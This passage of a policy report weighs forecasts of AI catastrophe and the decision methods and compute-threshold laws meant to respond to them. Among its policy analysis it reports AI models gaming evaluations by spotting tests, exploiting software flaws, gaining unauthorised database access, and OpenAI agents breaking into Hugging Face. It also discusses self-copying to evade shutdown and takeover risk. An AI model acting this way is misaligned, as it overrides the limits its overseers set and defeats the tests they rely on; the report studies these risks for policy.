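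Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if testers demonstrated this ability, and the concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years passed without such a demonstration. Even so, participants could expect the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

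FRI picked the participants for their opposing views, so the 250-fold gap does not measure disagreement among experts in general. It recruited many of the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI. But the study shows that well-informed people can understand each other's arguments and still disagree widely, so a government that waits for them to agree may wait for decades.

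The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts from the 2022 tournament with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, while experts had given 8.6%. Across four AI questions, superforecasters gave what actually happened an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that anyone who uses these estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters'. It does not show that the experts are right about extinction, because people can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

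Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no significant relationship with beliefs about long-term risk. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. This is a reason to prefer a survey's median to any one expert's estimate, although the median can't correct an error that most of the experts share.

### Capability and catastrophe in 2026

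FRI now surveys a standing panel of experts. Between May and June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In September it began publishing forecasts of a similar event from four leading AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) give these medians:

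| Source and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, whatever the rate of progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, whatever the rate of progress | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier extinction figures, because a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity and leave the rest to recover.

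The AI models' forecasts deserve some attention because a model matched superforecasters on FRI's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But, as with human forecasters, success on questions that have since been answered is weak evidence of skill at predicting an unprecedented catastrophe. The four models also disagreed, with estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do have changed faster. The AI Futures Project regularly publishes predictions about when AI will automate AI research. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system so useful for programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead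 (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

The change in November was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. A company with such a system would do better using AI alone than using the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The group changed its mind mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was progressing about twice as fast as before, and had guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration.

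These are predictions about capability. A forecast of catastrophe also requires a judgement about how dangerous rapid progress would be. As a rough illustration, suppose the slow and rapid scenarios were the only ones, and use the experts' probabilities of catastrophe by 2100, which are 2% for the slow scenario and 10% for the rapid one. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance gets an overall risk of 4.4%. If that person raises the 30% to 80% because of the news from the AI Futures Project, the risk rises to 8.4%. Even certainty of rapid progress would raise the risk only to 10%, unless the person also decides that rapid progress is more dangerous than the experts thought.

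Some well-known researchers give higher or more urgent warnings. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that a top researcher at the company gave that estimate in September, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. The wording gives a probability that something "could" happen, but presumably he meant the probability that it will. The same month, Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". In November, Forbes Australia reported that Christiano saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. These warnings come from people who know the technology well, but an official can't compare "meaningful"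 or "high" with a break-even probability without asking Christiano what number he has in mind.

The estimates show that many informed people consider the risk far too large to ignore. Even if AI progress is slow, the panel forecasts a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100. But the estimates are not good enough to decide whether to adopt a measure that would be worthwhile if the risk were 5% but wasteful if it were 2%.

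### Belief and plausibility

Some of the disagreement may come from asking for a single number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that probability handles randomness well and ignorance badly. He asks readers to imagine a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and you don't know what is on the others. He gives three numbers for the next roll:

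- **Belief in a star is 1/6**, because you know of one side that has a star.
- **The plausibility of a star is 4/6**, because two sides are blank and any of the remaining four might have a star.
- **The probability of a star is 1/3**, if you go by the sides you have seen.

In Dempster–Shafer theory, which deals mathematically with incomplete evidence, belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against it. If a witness who is 80% reliable says that Colonel Mustard is the murderer, your belief in his guilt is 0.8, but your belief in his innocence is 0, not 0.2, because an unreliable witness tells you nothing either way.

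Lohn proposes that experts assess the risk of AI catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C and plausibility is C + I. He calculates probability as C / (C + N), which leaves out ignorance. The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] therefore both give a probability of 0.25. An expert who gives the first claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe fairly unlikely, while one who gives the second knows almost nothing but has three times as much evidence against a catastrophe as for it.

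Lohn shows that even the sceptical and concerned groups in FRI's study might have had the same belief in catastrophe. In the triplets he invents for them, both groups have a belief of 0.0005, but the sceptics have far more evidence against a catastrophe.

His formula is not the only way to get a probability from a triplet, though. Another standard method divides the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, so the probability is C + I/2. The choice of method makes a large difference:

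| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Lohn's probability | Even-split probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Sceptics: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.0005 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Concerned: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The even split shrinks the 250-fold gap between the groups to a factor of two and raises the sceptics' probability to the 25% that the concerned group originally gave, even though neither group's evidence has changed.

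Neither method works well when ignorance is large. Suppose you have seen only one side of the die and it is blank. Lohn's formula gives a star a probability of 0, although any of the five unseen sides might have one. The even split gives about 0.42, which is more sensible, but it depends on how you list the outcomes. If you add a third possibility to the AI example, such as a near miss, catastrophe gets a third of the ignorance instead of half, and its probability falls from 0.50 to 0.33. Reporting belief and plausibility directly would be safer than converting them into a probability for use in a cost-benefit analysis.

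A plausibility of 0.997 means only that there is hardly any evidence against a catastrophe, though it sounds like near certainty of one. Possibility arguments start from the same lack of contrary evidence. Lohn expects that high plausibility figures may lead governments to act more aggressively. High plausibility alone doesn't justify this, because anything people know almost nothing about has a plausibility close to 1.

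It is also unclear how to combine estimates from several experts. Lohn considers two who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they leave the remaining 85% and 80% unassigned because they don't know what will happen, their combined belief in catastrophe is 0.32 and its plausibility is 1. If they instead assign the remainder to there being no catastrophe, one common rule gives a belief of 0.042, and another gives a belief of 0.03 with a plausibility of 0.32. These calculations all assume that the experts' evidence is independent. Combining estimates from experts who have read the same papers requires a different method, closer to averaging.

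Lohn admits that having several rules with different and sometimes paradoxical results is an important shortcoming. He also accepts that belief and plausibility could be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had less practice with them, and that policymakers should be just as sceptical of them, since experts are still trying "to quantify the unknowable". His practical proposal is only that policymakers keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, and then ask how strong the evidence is on each side. If an expert says 25% but admits to having almost no evidence either way, a minister learns something important that the estimate alone would not have shown.

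## Can policy be made without exact probabilities or a worst-case rule?

A minister who learns that an expert's 25% estimate rests on almost no evidence still has to decide what to do. She cannot compare benefits and costs with much confidence, and following maximin may mean banning a very useful technology. She could use robust decision making, in which analysts look for a policy that does reasonably well in many different futures, then search for the futures in which it fails.

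### How robust decision making works

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, describe a cycle that works roughly as follows:

1. List the available policies, the uncertain facts, and the standards by which different people would judge success.
2. Use a computer to run each policy through hundreds or thousands of futures, each a different combination of guesses about the uncertain facts.
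3. Calculate each policy's regret, or shortfall from the best policy, in each future.
4. Choose a promising policy and search for the futures in which its regret is large.
5. Revise the policy to cope with those futures, and test it again.
6. When revision stops helping, work out how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be before another policy was better.

Unlike minimax regret, this method does not let the single largest regret decide the matter.

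Lempert and colleagues tried this approach on economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. One policy held pollution per unit of output constant after 2010. It looked good until a computer search found futures in which cutting pollution in poor countries cost about ten times as much as in the past, and the policy ruined those countries' economies. The analysts then added an escape clause that relaxed the target whenever meeting it would cost more than 1% of GDP. The revised policy did badly in only 51 of 2,278 futures.

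This doesn't mean it had a 2% chance of failing, because the analysts had not chosen futures according to how likely they were. The analysts calculated that policymakers should keep the escape clause unless they thought each of the 51 futures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, which would give the 51 a combined probability of about 18%.

The method still relies on probabilities, because it ends with a break-even probability and someone has to judge whether the true figure is higher or lower. But this is one question about a specific kind of failure, and people who disagree about much else may be able to answer it.

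The method also needs a model to generate the futures. Lempert and colleagues used a simple one that divided the world into a rich North and a poor South, and did not offer their results as policy advice. For how people might lose control of AI, nobody has even a simple model that experts on both sides would accept, so analysts would have to write many of the futures by hand and decide which were plausible enough to include. Lempert and colleagues recommend including doubtful ones, since people can remove a silly future later but may never notice that an important one is missing.

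### A reporting law for AI incidents

In an invented example, a government is considering a law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents, such as a model breaking out of a test environment. The table shows the total loss under each policy, including the cost of the policy itself.

| Policy | AI does little harm | Disaster after visible warnings | Disaster after hidden warnings | Disaster without warning |
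|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No rule | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reporting | 5 | 600 | 1,005 | 1,005 |
| Reporting, inspections and power to suspend models | 20 | 150 | 300 | 1,020 |
| Official approval before release | 300 | 350 | 350 | 500 |

A reporting law imposes almost no burden, but it often fails. If developers hide the warnings, the law achieves nothing. Even if they report everything, the loss is 600, because officials cannot order anyone to stop. The government therefore adds inspections and a power to suspend models. The revised law is the best policy whenever there are warnings, and the loss is only 20 if AI does little harm.

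It still fails if disaster comes without warning, in which case official approval before release would have been better by 520. If the other three futures are equally likely, approval is the better policy once the chance of a disaster without warning exceeds about 25%. That threshold rises to 35% for someone sure that AI will otherwise do little harm, and falls to 9% for someone sure that developers would otherwise hide the warnings. Two officials who put the chance at 10% and 20% may therefore need to settle whether developers hide warnings, which inspectors can investigate.

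A real analysis would vary many more assumptions, such as how many incidents developers notice, how quickly officials respond, and how much time passes between the first warning and the disaster.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI changes quickly, but researchers need time to learn how it affects society. If governments act early, they may adopt ineffective or harmful measures that may become entrenched, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious dangers.

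A government that waits for better evidence may not get it. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss dangerous abilities. Researchers have good data on some harms that already occur, such as those from AI-generated media, but they rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies for dangers from future models. A government that acts only on strong evidence will therefore tend to deal with familiar harms first, whether or not they are the worst.

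Some mistakes are also easier to correct than others. A parliament can repeal a reporting law, although officials and companies that have adapted to it may resist. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies. This is a reason to accept weaker evidence for a measure that is easy to reverse, especially if it prevents an action that is hard to reverse.

### How much evidence should a policy need?

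Some politicians and researchers want strong evidence before governments regulate AI. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he called for an approach based on empirical evidence. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote that if governments adopt "highly committal policy", the risks in question "should meet a high evidentiary standard".

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Some effects of AI are also much easier to measure than others. A good record can be misleading too. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped persuade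 engineers to neglect safety warnings.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation by demanding more research. The comparison shows that people can make such demands in bad faith, but not that Newsom or Bommasani did. Their better argument is that some laws produce the evidence everyone says they want.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems (for example, by forbidding a release), and process regulation, which limits how they do it (for example, by requiring risk assessments and incident reports). They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but consider it a reason to adopt process regulation now. They list fifteen ways to produce evidence, including registration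 of advanced models, protection for whistleblowers, and independent risk assessments.

The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Members of Bommasani's group have since urged governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, and monitor harms after release. They also favour agreeing in advance how to respond if particular evidence appears. The main dispute is therefore about costly restrictions, and Casper and colleagues do not say how much evidence would justify them.

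A process rule can also have the effect of a substantive one. A law that requires an outside assessment after a model's release is a process rule. But if the developer must wait for the assessment before releasing the model, and the few qualified assessors are busy for six months, the law works much like a temporary ban, and its supporters need to justify the delay as well as the assessment itself.

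### Are cheap measures enough?

Advocates often argue that transparency, incident reporting and resilience are worthwhile whether the risk is high or low. Testing this claim means asking what each measure costs and how much danger would remain with it in place.

Casper and colleagues say that process rules impose light burdens and that major developers have already promised to do some of what the rules would require. They give no figures, but if a life is valued at $10 million, even a reporting law that cost $800 million would be worth the money if it reduced the chance of extinction by one in 100 million. Nobody could measure such a small effect, so the law's supporters would have a better argument if they pointed out that it also helps with harms that already happen, such as fraud and cyberattacks.

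Less obviously, transparency rules could reveal trade secrets or weaknesses that attackers could use, and they could discourage companies from looking for problems. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a dangerous design could later help the company's opponent in court. If a law punishes companies for what their records show but doesn't require them to keep records, regulators may end up with less evidence than before. Casper and colleagues therefore want laws to make the records compulsory.

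Resilience is society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Governments can prepare for an engineered disease, for example, by screening orders for dangerous DNA, detecting outbreaks early, stockpiling vaccines, and strengthening international rules. Much of this would also help against natural epidemics, so it could be worthwhile even if AI turned out to be harmless. But Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence of how well most resilience measures work against dangers from AI. They mention funding commitments of tens of millions of dollars by industry-linked initiatives, while Jones's calculations often supported spending hundreds of billions a year on reducing extinction risk.

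Even with more money, resilience has limits. Stockpiles and backup systems are useful after a disaster only if people survive to use them, and an AI system that had escaped control might keep attacking while they tried to recover. DNA screening can help prevent biological disasters, but not other kinds.

If transparency, reporting and resilience together removed a tenth of the danger, someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% would now put it at 0.09%, and might reasonably be satisfied. Someone who had put it at 25% would still put it at 22.5%, so for them the measures would not help nearly enough.

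So a cheap measure is not necessarily robust. In the reporting example, the simple law was never more than 5 worse than having no rule, but it was 705 worse than the best policy if developers hid the warnings. Cheap measures are much easier to defend as a complete policy if the government is ready to adopt strict ones when warnings appear and there is good reason to expect warnings in time.

### Outcomes nobody has listed

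All of these methods begin with a list of what might happen, and the list may be incomplete. After Lempert and colleagues had settled on the escape clause, they asked a group of experts to think of surprises that might defeat it. The experts suggested a technological breakthrough, a global epidemic, and a generation that lived in virtual worlds and cared nothing for the environment. None of these changed the choice of policy, although the breakthrough halved the odds at which another policy became better. The exercise is useful, but it can't test a policy against outcomes that none of the experts thought of.

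Standard decision theory starts with a list of outcomes and treats everything on the list as possible and everything else as impossible. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) propose instead giving each outcome a weight between 0 and 1 to show how fully it belongs on the list, and adding a "residual state" for everything unlisted. The weights are not probabilities and need not add up to 1, so a regulator can take one outcome more seriously without taking another less seriously.

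Nobody knows how good or bad an unlisted outcome would be, so Dominitz and Manski ask only for limits on how much better one option would be than another if such an outcome occurred. Suppose the regulator from the earlier examples has tested a model thoroughly for known dangers and gives "safe" a weight of 1, "dangerous" a weight of 0.005, and the residual state a weight of 0.1. On the listed outcomes, releasing the model beats holding it by 1 × 100 − 0.005 × 9,500, or 52.5. The decision depends on how much better holding would be in the residual state.

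| Advantage of holding in the residual state | After weighting by 0.1 | Decision |
|---|---:|---|
| Between 100 and 400 | 10 to 40 | Release |
| Between 200 and 5,000 | 20 to 500 | Undecided |
| Between 1,000 and 5,000 | 100 to 500 | Hold |

In the undecided case, a weighted version of minimax regret would favour holding, because the largest weighted regret would be 500 (0.1 × 5,000) from releasing and 100 (1 × 100) from holding.

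Dominitz and Manski use this approach to interpret the precautionary principle. They cite the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who argued in 2013 that the case for precaution arises when one option's consequences are well understood and another's depend heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks will make the less familiar option look better than it is. In the last row of the table, the regulator holds the model because she assumes that surprises would do at least 1,000 more harm after a release.

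That assumption needs a defence. Manson's objection applies here too, since a ban might lead to something nobody has thought of. If holding could as easily turn out 5,000 worse than releasing as 5,000 better, the residual state gives the regulator no reason to prefer either. Reversibility may give her a reason to delay, because she can end a delay when she learns something new but cannot recall an open-weight model. This is a good argument for a short delay, but a weaker one for a long ban that lets a reckless rival take the lead.

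The regulator also has no obvious way to choose the weight of 0.1 or the limits on the harm. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may struggle to weight the residual state, and plan to study whether real decision-makers find such weights useful. But even a regulator who cannot supply the numbers can ask an advocate of precaution why they expect surprises to be worse after a release than after a delay.

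## Do compute thresholds target possible danger or likely danger?

Developers release thousands of AI models a year, and no regulator can examine them all. Legislators have mostly used training compute, the total number of calculations performed in training a model, to decide which ones to examine. Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an A100, a chip widely used for AI in the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, about 10,000 of these chips would need a year to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several laws.

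Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate a model's training compute, but not its test results, before training begins. A cloud provider can check the compute figure without seeing how the model works. A developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold will usually get a weaker model. Heim and Koessler also estimated in 2024 that the computing for a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, so a threshold at that level spares small companies.

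Compute is only indirectly connected with danger. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. If each of these three links had a correlation of 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and each quantity depended only on the one before, compute and risk would have a correlation of only about 0.5. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can defend itself.

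### What crossing the line triggers

Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, companies training or planning to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations had to notify the government, explain how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of their safety tests. They did not need permission to train or release a model. The order was meant for models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that "could be easily modified" to do so. This had to be a possibility argument, because no publicly known model had yet crossed the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

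The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Although the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, officials can apply the presumption without estimating any probability. The burden of proof is on the provider. If it can't show that its model is an exception, it must still carry out these duties, but it doesn't have to withdraw the model.

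California's law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including computation used to modify a model after its first training run. Developers of models above this threshold must publish information about a new model when they release it, and normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. According to an analysis for a committee of the California Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

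The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must be more than a bare possibility, but the definition sets no minimum probability. The California Legislature's summary of the law similarly refers to assessing "the potential for catastrophic risk" when developers use their models internally. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which influenced the law, describes substantial risks that "could have far-reaching consequences".

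New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. New York also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its law takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to the trade publication The Paypers. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, much like the audits California dropped.

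Under these laws, crossing a compute threshold mostly obliges a company to investigate and to tell others what it finds. None of them stops a company from releasing a model merely because it crossed the threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because it produces evidence that legislators can use later. The paper adds that some risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented, because models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases.

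Those incidents have led California officials to seek stronger powers. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends mandatory safety standards and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. It says current developments "could" lead to more frequent dangerous incidents, and that without stronger oversight the risk of catastrophe "will mount". The second claim is about likelihood, and the escapes are evidence for it, though they don't show how likely a catastrophe is.

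In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers its narrowness a mistake. The compute threshold may not have been the problem. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so even when the threshold covers a dangerous model, the law may not require a report if control of it is lost.

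### A threshold as a screening test

A compute threshold, like a medical screening test, is easy to apply but often wrong. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, of which 10 are dangerous, and the threshold flags 8 of the dangerous models and 12 safe ones. A flagged model then has a 40% chance (8/20) of being dangerous, compared with 5% for a model chosen at random. The other 2 dangerous models are among the 180 below the threshold.

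This is easily good enough for a reporting duty. Suppose a report costs 5 units and, as in the regulator's table, releasing a dangerous model does 10,000 units of harm. The expected harm from releasing a flagged model is 4,000 units, so the duty is worthwhile if reports prevent at least one in 800 of these harms.

A ban is harder to justify. With a 40% chance of danger, a flagged model in the regulator's table has an expected value of −3,400 if released, 340 if held for tests and 0 if banned. Holding is best, because a ban would also block the 12 safe models among the 20 flagged. Without useful tests, however, a ban would be much better than releasing all 20.

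Could legislators justify a ban by moving the line? The table shows two alternatives.

| Line | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 10 | 60 | 14% | 0 |
| Middle | 8 | 12 | 40% | 2 |
| High | 4 | 1 | 80% | 6 |

With the high line, banning flagged models is better than holding them, because 80% of them are dangerous, which is above the break-even point of 64.3%. But the high line misses most of the dangerous models. The low line catches them all, but a ban would then block 60 safe models along with the 10 dangerous ones, so testing all 70 would be better.

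Someone arguing from possibility will worry most about the dangerous models a compute threshold misses, and will want to lower the threshold. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, take this attitude to a related problem. They want to limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, and think it is better to count harmless work by mistake than to miss work that speeds up progress. Even people who strongly prefer false alarms to misses have to consider the downsides of false alarms. Westover and Sheffield don't count everything a company does, partly because they want companies to use the remaining compute for safety research.

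Real legislators have no past catastrophes to use in filling in the table. They can still justify a reporting duty, because it is worthwhile even if the true chance is far below 40%. To justify a ban, they would need reason to believe the chance is high, or that no test could separate the dangerous models from the safe ones.

### Hooker's criticism and the evidence since

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds is the computer scientist Sara Hooker's 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). She points out that small new models often outperform much larger old ones, and concludes that fixed thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk.

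Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misunderstood what thresholds were for. They agreed that compute is a crude measure, and concluded that it should trigger only light or provisional duties. Regulators should then use better measures, such as capability thresholds, to decide which models need strict safeguards. They compared this with the EU's rule that online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must assess their risks. That number is a convenient way to decide which platforms to check, and doesn't mark the point at which a platform becomes dangerous.

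They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. It weakens mainly through algorithmic progress, the discovery of methods that achieve the same ability with less computation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many tests of AI on a single scale to compare old and new models. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, faster than earlier estimates. At that rate, the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold every 15 months. A model that required 10²⁶ operations in May 2024, when Heim and Koessler's paper appeared, would require only about 10²⁴ by December 2026.

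Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that were among the most capable in the world, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He says that recent growth in ability has come mainly from algorithmic progress. Models below the threshold are not "frontier models" under SB 53, however capable they are. A developer that has crossed the threshold with one model still has duties as a company, but it does not have to publish SB 53's release report for a model that stays below it.

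Hooker was right about fixed numbers. Some of the best models in the world now fall below a threshold that no known model had crossed in 2023. But compute can still be a useful filter, because among models built at the same time with similar methods, the ones with more compute still tend to be more capable. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Heim and Koessler recommended regular updates to the threshold, and their proposal still works if regulators make them. California has made this difficult, since changing the number requires new legislation.

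Lowering the threshold is the obvious response, but it has drawbacks too. A draft federal bill written by Anthropic would set it at 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected in October that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he considers the threshold about 100 times too low, since leading models use around 10²⁷ operations. Kaplan published his figures four days after Sacks repeated his objection. If most new Claude models use less than 10²⁶ operations, many of the models the bill is meant to cover use less than ten times the proposed threshold.

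Sacks's worry about smaller companies is still reasonable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Kaplan's figures suggest that the second forecast may be too high, because companies can now build excellent models without crossing 10²⁶. But a fixed threshold would still cover more models as computing gets cheaper, including many far from the frontier. That is tolerable if companies only have to file a report, but much less so if they have to wait months for permission.

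Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses after training. A model can often solve harder problems if its user lets it spend more computation on each answer, so a model below the threshold may perform as well as one above it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that this has limits, and that a model like GPT-4 probably could not make good use of 100,000 times as much computation per answer. Some newer systems, though, kept improving with up to 10,000 times as much. A law could set a lower threshold for models run this way, but officials would then have to know how people were using a model as well as how its developer had trained it.

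Loss is another alternative to compute as the basis for a threshold. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on loss limits and promise not to pass each one until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. A loss limit would account for more efficient training methods, which a compute threshold does not. But as Kaplan points out, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

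### Limits far below today's leading models

Some people want to use compute thresholds to stop development altogether. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that governments could use to block large training runs by controlling the supply of chips, licensing their use, or building restrictions into the hardware.

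The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that has long warned of extinction from superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would forbid training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations and would monitor training runs above 10²². Sixteen H100s, which are more powerful chips than the A100, would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so the agreement would not try to stop people from using them, but it would forbid training them further with more than 10²³ operations.

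A limit this low makes sense only on the pessimistic assumption that better algorithms might let someone build a superintelligence with far less computation than leading developers use today. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need. The table shows how many years it would take for better methods to bring the requirement down to the legal limit if it is 10²⁷ or 10²⁸ operations with current methods.

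| Operations needed today | Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a limit of 10²⁶ fails | Years until a limit of 10²⁴ fails |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10²⁷ | Sixfold | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 10²⁷ | Twofold | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 10²⁸ | Sixfold | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 10²⁸ | Twofold | 6.6 | 13.3 |

At the sixfold rate, making the limit a hundred times stricter gains only about two and a half years. Slowing progress to a twofold rate gains much more, which is why the agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms. That restriction is probably the agreement's weakest point, because inspectors can count chips in a data centre much more easily than they can find out what a few researchers have worked out on a whiteboard.

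The limit may already be out of date. Its drafters set it slightly below the computation used to train leading models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If efficiency has improved sixfold a year since then, 10²⁴ operations now achieve about as much as 10²⁵ did then, so a developer could build a better model than DeepSeek-V3 without exceeding the limit. However, the agreement allows officials to adjust its limits as they learn more.

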